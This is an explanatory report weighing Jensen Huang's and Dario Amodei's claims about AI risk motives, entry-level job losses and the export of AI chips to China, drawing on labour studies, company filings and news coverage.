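Nvidia and Anthropic did little business with each other until late 2025, when Anthropic was growing quickly and could not get enough computing power from its existing partners. That November, less than four months after Amodei's "outrageous lie" interview, Nvidia and Microsoft signed their first major agreements with Anthropic. The three chief executives announced the agreements together on a split screen, and Amodei praised Nvidia for helping to start the AI boom. Nvidia's next quarterly filing described an agreement to invest "up to $10 billion in Anthropic",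 subject to conditions.

Nvidia was considering putting $10 billion into Anthropic's share listing when Huang told CBS that company leaders must have ulterior reasons for their warnings. Stanciuc (2026) reported the possible investment in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* on the day Amodei called for a slowdown. Three days earlier, Nvidia had backed a funding round for Mistral, a French rival of Anthropic.

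On 10 November a filing showed that Nvidia and six other suppliers had agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing price, according to 每经网's *谷歌、英伟达等七家公司承诺向Anthropic投资260亿美元* (2026). Google committed $10 billion and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips, committed $2.5 billion. The listing was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. When it closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) put its size at 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, and said the suppliers' purchase had closed too.

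Nvidia received 120,481,927 shares, about 0.9% of Anthropic, for its $10 billion. Cape Fear Advisors connects this purchase with the 2025 agreement but says the link is its own inference. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, the shares Nvidia bought were worth about $11.7 billion, a paper gain of about $1.7 billion.

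The investment gives Nvidia little power over Anthropic. Nvidia holds non-voting shares, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The investment is also unlikely to have much effect on what Huang says. 每经网 reported in May that Nvidia had taken in $81.6 billion in a single quarter, about 48 times the paper gain. If anything, the stake gives Huang a small reason to speak well of Anthropic, but he has often criticized it.

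His interest in selling chips is much larger, and the investments serve it. At the Goldman Sachs conference, he answered critics who say that Nvidia props up its own sales by financing its customers. "We put in one, and a hundred comes back in," he said, to laughter. He meant it as a defence, since an investor who gets back a hundred times what it put in is hardly creating artificial demand. But if so much of AI companies' spending goes to Nvidia, Huang has a lot to lose from anything that makes them spend less.

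### What Anthropic gains, and what a slowdown would cost it

Anthropic could profit from Amodei's warnings in several ways. A reputation for care helps it sell AI to banks, hospitals and other customers that worry about accidents. New safety rules could burden its smaller rivals more than Anthropic. And if the industry had slowed down in September 2026, when Anthropic was ahead by most accounts, rivals would have found it harder to catch up.

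But Anthropic has also made commitments that assume rapid growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimates from the company's prospectus that it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion in hand. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one lease alone commits Anthropic to pay Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Anthropic was profitable and could keep selling its current models during a slowdown, but these bills would be harder to pay if better models arrived late.

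The warnings have also hurt Amodei politically. Olson writes that his talk of catastrophe and his calls for global safety standards have strained his relations with Trump. Anthropic also clashed with the Pentagon over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted the company. Huang's optimism has been much better for his relations with the White House. The political harm to Amodei makes it less likely that he warns about AI only to help his business.

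Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to people who might buy its shares, offers a more direct test of the "doom marketing" theory. If Anthropic exaggerated the danger of AI to raise money, it would be expected to do so there. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks it was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". This is good evidence against the theory.

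But Amodei was warning the public while his company tried to sound normal to investors, which raises another doubt. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Amodei had said in September that this should go ahead "very carefully, if at all". The prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down alone. These positions are compatible if Amodei sincerely thinks that the race is dangerous and that no company can leave it without losing. But the public then has to judge him by what he proposes for everyone, since his own company intends to keep racing until the others agree to slow down.

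Amodei cannot simply blame shareholders for that, because he has more freedom than most chief executives to act on his warnings. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also not bound to put its shareholders' profits first. Olson suggests that the company may have to soften its approach to Washington now that it has public shareholders, but they have little power to make it do so.

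### How much a motive proves

Erik Gordon, the University of Michigan professor who thought Huang should address people's fears more directly, has the most sensible view of Huang's motives. "You can't ignore that he's talking his own book," he told Bomey, using a finance term for promoting what benefits one's own investments. But Gordon did not think Huang was "merely self-serving" and called him "genuinely a techno-optimist". Huang's optimism is unsurprising, since he became very rich by building a company on the expectation that computing would keep getting more useful.

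Coxon's post is evidence that the people warning of catastrophe are sincere. He called the warning "not a marketing stunt", and he was leaving the industry, so he had no product to promote. He could report what his colleagues believed, but he was less well placed to say how their employers used those beliefs, since a company can use its researchers' sincere fears as marketing. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is perhaps even better evidence, because he was staying at the company and the admission reflects badly on it.

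Even if one of the men were insincere, his claim could be true. A locksmith who warns you about burglars wants to sell you a lock, but there may still be burglars in the neighbourhood, and you can check the crime figures to find out. The Hugging Face break-in that Amodei mentions did happen, and the Hinton forecast about radiologists that Huang mentions was wrong, whatever either man hopes to gain by bringing them up. An interested speaker may leave out facts that don't suit him, though, so it is worth checking what the other side says.

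A motive matters much more when you have to take someone's word for something. If Huang would call AI safe whether or not it was, hearing him say so shouldn't change your opinion. This is a problem for the 0% he gave CBS, because he offered no argument that anyone could check. Amodei has the same problem when he says that AI is speeding up its own development, since much of the evidence is inside Anthropic and a few competitors. He has at least proposed embedding evaluators who could look at that evidence and report what they find.

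## Will AI destroy half of entry-level office jobs?

By late 2026 AI had not come close to destroying half of entry-level office jobs. But Amodei's forecast, made in May 2025, runs until May 2030, and several studies have found that employers are hiring fewer young people for the work AI does best. Huang's and Amodei's views on jobs can be tested against some data, unlike their views on extinction.

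### What Amodei forecast

Axios reported on 28 May 2025 that, according to Amodei, AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The article mentioned technology, finance, law and consulting. This wording is Axios's paraphrase, so "could" may not be Amodei's word. Axios quoted him directly describing a future in which medicine has cured cancer and the economy grows by 10% a year, but "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this a "very possible scenario" in his mind.

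Huang was answering this forecast when he criticised Amodei at VivaTech two weeks later, but some of his later replies have addressed a different one. In July 2026 he told Axios that it was "complete nonsense" to think AI would destroy "half of the American jobs". That is a much larger claim than Amodei's, because most American workers are not in entry-level office jobs.

The unemployment figure is the more dramatic part of what Amodei did say. US unemployment stood at 4.2% in June 2026. A rise to 10%, about the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, would put nearly 10 million more people out of work.

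Axios also reported that Amodei and others feared companies would first stop creating new jobs, then stop filling the jobs of people who left, and then replace their remaining workers with AI. If so, hiring would fall before a wave of layoffs, and young people looking for their first job would notice first.

### How Amodei's forecast changed

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace the least skilled workers first, then more skilled ones. He warned that it could create a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work.

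Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May, when he shared a stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could strain the economy in unusual ways. Lichtenberg wondered whether Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence or because gloomy forecasts had become a political liability.

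Amodei was gloomier again a month later, writing in his June policy essay that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, because AI copies human thinking so broadly. He did not say what share of jobs would be lost or when. In the accompanying policy framework, Anthropic (2026) expected some displacement, "though we cannot say how much".

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* that Amodei has walked back his prediction. That description fits Amodei's remarks in May better than his essay in June. He still worries about job losses, but he has become much less precise about how many jobs will be lost and when. His newer position is easier to defend, partly because it would be harder to prove wrong.

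### What Huang expects instead

Huang gave his fullest early reply in July 2025, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario*. He expected more jobs overall, though he said that "some people will lose jobs". He argued that people have always found more to do, and that farm machinery did not leave everybody out of work. Amodei's warning would be "absolutely correct", he said, if people had no new ideas and already did all the work that humanity would ever need, because companies would then use higher productivity to employ fewer people.

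Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that companies building AI had an obligation to be open about its possible effects on the economy. He did not defend the numbers in Amodei's forecast.

During 2026 Huang increasingly emphasized the distinction between a job's tasks and its purpose. A software engineer's task is writing code, but the purpose is to solve problems and find new needs. AI can take over the coding, which gives the engineer time to solve more problems. Huang told an audience at Y Combinator, which funds startups, that the story of AI destroying jobs was "exactly backwards", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

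Huang often uses radiology as his example because of Hinton's failed forecast. AI now helps to read scans, but hospitals have long queues of patients, so Huang says they can treat more people and need more radiologists and nurses to do it. The number of practising radiologists in the US grew by about 12% between 2010 and 2022, but this does not show that AI caused the growth. Much of that period came before hospitals had useful AI, and the number of radiologists depends heavily on how many training places there are.

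Huang also expects AI to create manual work. In a June interview with Fox News (*Jensen Huang*, 2026), he said new data centres and chip plants had put electricians, welders, technicians and construction workers in great demand. By September he was predicting "hundreds of thousands" of new jobs (Fore, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI will create 'hundreds of thousands'*). But Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) points out that many of the construction jobs are temporary and that a finished data centre needs far fewer people. Manual work would also do little for a law graduate who wanted to be a lawyer.

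Huang's tone became harsher over the year. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026) reported on 2 May that he had called it "ridiculous" to scare people with predictions that AI would eliminate 50% of entry-level jobs. He was speaking to the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. Huang said such predictions come from chief executives like himself, and that "somehow because they became CEOs you adopt a God complex". He wanted people to keep to the facts, and estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. Ma's report does not explain how he reached that estimate. The estimate also seems to count only jobs gained, so it cannot show whether AI has created more jobs than it has removed.

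On 1 June Huang told an audience in Taipei that talk of AI reducing jobs was "complete nonsense", according to PC Gamer's *'People talk about AI reducing jobs, complete nonsense'* (2026). He repeated the phrase about jobs to Axios in July. A September headline, *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (Bolt, 2026), was about the end of humanity rather than jobs.

Taken literally, "complete nonsense" contradicts Huang's own statements that some people will lose their jobs. He most likely means that AI will not reduce the total number of jobs. Even if that is right, Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs could come true, because the new jobs might go to other people.

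### When cheaper work creates more work

Economists call Huang's argument the Jevons paradox. The 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently, Britain burned more coal, because steam became worth using for many more things. Similarly, if AI makes legal advice cheaper, more people may hire lawyers. Whether this saves lawyers' jobs depends on how much more advice people buy.

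Suppose a town's accounting firms employ 100 people, each of whom spends half their time entering and checking figures. If AI takes over those tasks at almost no cost, each set of accounts will need half as much human work.

| Demand for accounts | People needed |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50 |
| Grows by half | 75 |
| Doubles | 100 |
| Triples | 150 |

So demand has to double to keep everyone employed. In general, if AI takes over a share *s* of the work, demand must reach 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times its old level. For the 90% that Amodei mentioned in May, demand would have to be ten times as high.

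Lower prices are supposed to bring in the extra customers, but prices usually fall by less than the work does. If wages make up 60% of the firms' costs, halving the work cuts costs by 30%. Even if the firms pass on the whole saving, a 30% price cut would have to double the demand for accounts, which seems unlikely because most businesses need only one set a year. Such a large increase in demand is more plausible for software. Huang thinks the world wants far more software than programmers have had time to write, and he told the Special Competitive Studies Project that "we need a trillion lines of code written", compared with a supposed fixed demand of a billion a day.

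Both men can also be right. Suppose 50 of the 100 accountants are juniors who do all the entering and checking, and the other 50 are seniors who do everything else. If demand doubles, the town needs 100 seniors and no juniors. The profession has lost no jobs overall, as Huang predicts, but its entry-level jobs are all gone, which is worse than Amodei predicted. The firms would then need another way to train seniors, so they might keep some juniors at a short-term loss, though each firm would be tempted to let its competitors do the training.

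People who lose work in one occupation can move to another, as in Huang's farming example. Around 1900, roughly four in ten American workers worked on farms, and now fewer than one in fifty do. Food became cheaper, but demand for it did not grow enough to keep all those workers on farms. They found jobs in factories, shops and offices, doing work that farm machines could not do.

Amodei doubts that this will happen as easily with AI, because a "general labor substitute" could also do many of the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. Workers might also have too little time to adjust. Lichtenberg gives the example of cash machines, which took two decades to sharply reduce the number of bank tellers. That gave many tellers time to retire or retrain, which they would not have had if AI had done the same in two years.

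Neither objection is certain. AI may stay unreliable at some parts of most jobs, and people may prefer human nurses or teachers even when a machine is good enough. Anthropic's framework notes that companies also have some choice, since they can use AI to produce the same amount with fewer people or to produce more with the same number. It urges them to decide in advance how to use the time that AI frees. But it also suggests that governments should regulate how quickly companies replace workers if unemployment reaches around 10%, and that the rules must apply to all companies, because one that held back alone would lose its market to the others. Amodei makes the same argument about slowing down AI itself.

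### What has happened to young workers

Economists test these ideas by comparing jobs that are more and less "exposed" to AI, where exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. Most early studies judged exposure by what AI could do in theory, according to the investment firm Apollo's *Impact of AI on U.S. Labor Market* (2026). Newer studies also use records of how people use AI.

The best-known evidence for Amodei's worry is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. They found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They found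 no comparable fall among older workers in the same occupations. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI mostly to replace tasks rather than as an assistant.

The Stanford economists allowed for changes at each company, so firms that had a bad year and cut staff at all levels would not explain the result. They found a similar pattern after excluding technology companies, many of which had overhired during the pandemic. These findings make AI a more likely cause but do not prove it. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and companies may find it easiest to save money by not hiring beginners.

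Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University found something similar in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025). They followed about 285,000 American companies and counted a company as adopting AI if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. From early 2023, the number of junior employees at these adopters fell relative to other companies, while the number of senior employees kept growing. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not firing more, which matches the first stage that Axios described in 2025. But companies that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

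Other research has found little effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant change in either and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data are unusually good because workers reported whether they used AI, so it did not have to be guessed from their job titles. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots and had few agents that could do long tasks alone. Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones.

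Anthropic's economists have not found the damage their chief executive predicted. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined estimates of what AI can do with data on how people use Claude, and compared the results with a large US government survey of households. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) stressed another of the study's findings, that companies use AI for only a fraction of what it can do. This partly explains why the effects have been small so far, and it means they could grow even if AI stopped improving.

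McCrory, who leads economic research at Anthropic, repeated the analysis with newer data in July and found that unemployment had still not risen faster among highly exposed workers than among others. He wrote that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now." Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory also found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, which supports Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs. McCrory agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened over the past year. Anthropic would benefit if people believed AI was harmless to workers, but McCrory was publicly contradicting its chief executive.

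The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a job at a law firm may work in a shop or stay at university, and would not be counted as unemployed in either case. Workers aged 22 to 25 are also a small part of the workforce, so they can struggle without much effect on national figures.

Estimates of the jobs lost so far are small too. Goldman Sachs estimated earlier in 2026 that AI was removing a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most, down from a previous estimate of 16,000. That comes to 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of the American workforce. One of the bank's economists, Joseph Briggs, expects AI to displace about 15 million people, or 9% of the workforce, over the next decade. That would be a huge change, but many of them could find other work during those ten years.

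Layoff announcements look more alarming. The Miami Herald reports that American employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned job cuts in May 2026, more than they blamed on any other cause. But these are the companies' own explanations, and a company may prefer investors to think it is modernising rather than struggling with weak sales. Axios notes that some analysts think the companies are mostly moving money to other uses.

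### Whose forecast looks better so far

The evidence so far favors Huang on the total number of jobs. Unemployment was close to 4% more than a year after Amodei's warning, and even the studies that find harm to young workers do not find it spreading to everyone else. But Amodei seems to have been more accurate about who would suffer first. He singled out entry-level office workers in May 2025, three months before the Stanford study appeared, and the evidence since then has mostly pointed to the same group.

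A relative fall of 13% in the most exposed occupations is still far from Amodei's forecast that half of all entry-level office jobs will be lost. To reach half by May 2030, the losses would have to become much faster and spread to many more occupations. That could happen if AI is accelerating as he says, but the studies don't test this, because they measure what employers did with the AI of 2023 to early 2026, and much of the acceleration he describes came later.

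In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. In the mildest, AI matters about as much as the internet did, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The most extreme has no historical precedent and is the source of the headline of Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026). In that scenario, AI improves itself and companies adopt it quickly. Employment in jobs that mainly involve thinking falls by 21.5% between mid-2026 and 2030, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%.

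The economists gave no probabilities, and they left out recessions and financial crises, which could change the results a great deal. Still, even their most extreme scenario only just enters Amodei's range of 10% to 20%, near the end of his five years. A fall of 21.5% across all levels of experience could include the loss of half the entry-level jobs, but only if the fall were much steeper for beginners than for everyone else.

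### Do such forecasts put young people off?

Huang thinks the forecasts do damage. He told the Special Competitive Studies Project that it would be "hurtful" if people convinced graduates not to become software engineers and the country turned out to need more of them than ever. He later extended this argument to going to college at all when he spoke to Ezra Klein. His own message to students is much more optimistic, and Fast Company (2026) quotes him as saying in April that it was a better time to be in school and graduating "than ever".

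There is some evidence from radiology, Huang's favourite example, that forecasts can have this effect. Bo Gong and colleagues published a survey of Canadian medical students in 2019, three years after Hinton's advice about radiologists. About one in six of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because they were anxious about AI. Radiologists turned out to be in short supply, so those students may have given up a good career unnecessarily.

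The evidence on software is weaker. Most of the computing programmes that replied to a Computing Research Association survey of North American universities in autumn 2025 had fewer undergraduates than the year before. But total undergraduate numbers in the US rose slightly that autumn, which counts against Huang's fear that young people will give up on college. Students may have avoided computing because they saw recent graduates struggling to find work, rather than because they had heard Amodei's forecast. No study seems to have separated the two causes.

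Huang supports his case with data from the job site Indeed showing rising demand for software engineers. This is reassuring for experienced engineers, but it does not show how many of the vacancies are open to beginners. In the Stanford data, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its late-2022 peak and July 2025, so students had some reason to worry regardless of anyone's predictions.

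Amodei's forecast might have been more useful to students if he had given odds or said which jobs would go first. But Huang's reassurance could also do harm, because if he is wrong, students who take his advice could spend years and a lot of money preparing for jobs that employers no longer offer to beginners.

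## Should advanced chips be sold to China?

More Nvidia chips would help Chinese companies build better AI, so Amodei has a fairly strong case for withholding them, provided the US can enforce a ban, which it has struggled to do so far. Huang argues that bans also push China to build its own chip industry, and some evidence supports this.

The two companies were already arguing about chips in the spring of 2025, before Huang criticised Amodei at VivaTech. Each would benefit from the policy it supports. Selling to China would give Nvidia a huge market, while restricting sales would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, many of which offer cheap open-weight models.

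### What export controls do, and why chips matter

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for AI chips. The bureau has expanded them "in fits and starts" since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest version by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rules are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run frontier AI.

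Computing power matters because models trained with more of it get better in a fairly predictable way, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gave a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each step costs ten times as much as the last, so a company with a tenth of its rival's chips would be about one step behind.

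Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to train a model of a given quality. Amodei guessed that the cost was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that chips remain important because smarter models are so valuable that companies spend the savings on building them, and so keep buying more chips.

### The rules from 2025 to December 2026

At the start of 2025, Nvidia could not sell its best chips to China, but it could sell the H20, which it had designed to stay within American export limits. Amodei noted that the H20 was less efficient for training models but good for running them. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

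President Biden's administration had issued a much broader plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. It would have sorted countries into three tiers, with few restrictions on close allies, strict ones on adversaries such as China, and some limits on most other countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. Nvidia routed the chips through the US so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the newer Blackwell generation stayed off limits.

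Few chips reached China at first. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the US had by then licensed a wider group of buyers. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

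Much of the resistance came from Beijing. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China let in its first H200s only in August, for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company apparently had American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's brief absence, announced this on 17 November.

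That same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against getting around the controls by renting chips in data centres over the internet. Chinese companies could rent chips in countries such as Malaysia without having to import them. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with computing power above a low threshold, equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers, and it formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule.

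By December 2026, Nvidia was not selling H200s to China, and Chinese companies were losing much of their access to its chips abroad. This was close to what Amodei had asked for. But the government had not banned the H200 again, so Nvidia could presumably resume sales if both governments allowed them.

The US government has also used export controls against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 it restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the first time it had used these powers on frontier models rather than on chips and related technology, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). For part of 2026, the US was therefore restricting exports of Anthropic's best models while licensing the sale of powerful chips to China.

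### Why Amodei wants to withhold chips

Amodei wrote his 2025 essay just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed nearly as well as American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed, since a company with restricted access to chips had nearly caught up.

Amodei disagreed. He thought that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly as good as American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its cost was about what he would expect from the normal fall in prices. DeepSeek also reportedly owned 50,000 Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the largest American AI companies had. Some of the chips were H20s, which were legal, and others were H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the US banned them in October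 2023. Any H100s must have been smuggled, he wrote, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the export controls.

Amodei's main argument concerned AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". He expected it to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, the US and China would both have such AI, and China might direct more of it to military uses. If China could not, only the US and its allies would have it, at least for a time. He thought they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

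He said he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Export controls cannot easily do one without the other, because a hospital and an army can use the same chips.

Anthropic asked the government to act on this argument. In March 2025 it called the H20 a "loophole" and asked the administration to close it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). In April it supported the Diffusion Rule but asked for a stricter version. Under the rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could get the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without permission. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic argued that smugglers could make many purchases just below that limit, and asked for more money for enforcement.

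Anthropic's full submission, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited Epoch AI's estimate that American developers were increasing their training compute fivefold each year, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, the American advantage would more than quadruple in three years. Anthropic took this as a sign that the controls were working. But it dated the Chinese slowdown to late 2021, almost a year before the main controls began in October 2022, so something else must have at least started it.

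The submission also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the embargo on advanced chips was his main constraint. Three months earlier, Amodei had written that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American companies. They can both be right if DeepSeek had enough chips for the models it had already built but not for the much larger ones it wanted to build next. In that case, the success of its early models is weak evidence about whether the controls work.

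### "Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

Amodei made the same case more bluntly after Trump approved H200 sales to China. "I think this is crazy," he told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, shortly after Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he added, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

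eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) gives a longer version in which the seller boasts that "Boeing made the casings". This part of the comparison seems to be aimed at Huang's argument that America gains influence when other countries build on its technology. A country that sold a bomb would still have some of its own industry inside it, but no control over where it went off. In another session at Davos, Amodei questioned that argument directly, according to Analytics India Magazine (2026).

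Comparing chips to nuclear weapons is an exaggeration. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, but an H200 can run a translation service, and China already has AI models and chips of its own. Enriched uranium would be a closer match, because it can fuel a power station or a bomb. Countries trade uranium for peaceful uses under inspection, but no similar system exists for checking what a Chinese data centre does with its chips. The nuclear weapons comparison is a poor description of one sale of H200s, but it conveys how powerful Amodei expects AI to become. Someone who expects much less from AI, as Huang does, has little reason to accept it.

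### Baby bumps, lobsters and smuggling

Anthropic claimed in an April 2025 statement that China had "sophisticated smuggling operations", with documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters.

Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in these ways. It also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic answered that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that the smuggling and shell companies were well documented.

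Anthropic had not invented the stories. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traces them to a 2022 report on the technology site Wccftech. But Wccftech wrote in *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters* that the odd cases it had covered mostly involved parts for home computers. Nvidia was right to object to the stories, because they were poor evidence about the smuggling of AI chips, which companies usually install in heavy servers.

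Nvidia's joke did not answer the more serious claim about shell companies and hundreds of millions of dollars. Two weeks later Huang went further and said he saw no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips to China (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025). But in December 2026 he told senators that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Anthropic was therefore right that smuggling was happening, although it chose bad examples.

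The scale of the smuggling also matters for Amodei's argument. He wrote in 2025 that a buyer could hide $1 billion of trade in chips but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. According to a headline that appears alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped make possible more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. If the figure is right, a single network came close to the level that Amodei thought would be hard to hide, and reporters found out about it only after the sales. Huang says he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

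### Why Huang wants to sell

Huang set out his argument on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. According to the transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he compared AI to a five-layer cake and assessed the race between the United States and China in each layer.

| Layer | Huang's assessment in December 2025 |
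|---|---|
| Energy | China has twice as much as the US |
| Chips | The US is "generations ahead" |
| Infrastructure | China builds much faster; a US data centre takes about three years |
| Models | The US is about six months ahead at the frontier, but China is well ahead in open-source models |
| Applications | The Chinese public is far more positive about AI, so the US could fall behind in using it |

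Huang thinks chips are the layer where the American lead is largest, and he fears that the US will waste it by leaving the Chinese market. He told CSIS that the US had "conceded" the world's second-largest technology market. He argued that Chinese engineers would have to build their own complete set of chips and software, which China would then export. His example was Huawei, the Chinese company that now makes AI chips. Western countries shut it out of their 5G networks, but it grew large on sales at home and exported its equipment to much of the developing world.

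Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes a lot of work. As long as Chinese developers use CUDA, Chinese chipmakers find it harder to win customers. Olson sums up Huang's aim as keeping Beijing "hooked on American innovation". Anthropic agrees that the software is hard to replace, but it told the government that China's weak software made the chip controls more effective, because Chinese companies would have to spend years catching up.

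Huang also argued that export controls had failed to achieve their aim. He told CSIS that people had said China's AI industry would fall behind without American chips, but that this "absolutely has not happened". He said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%.

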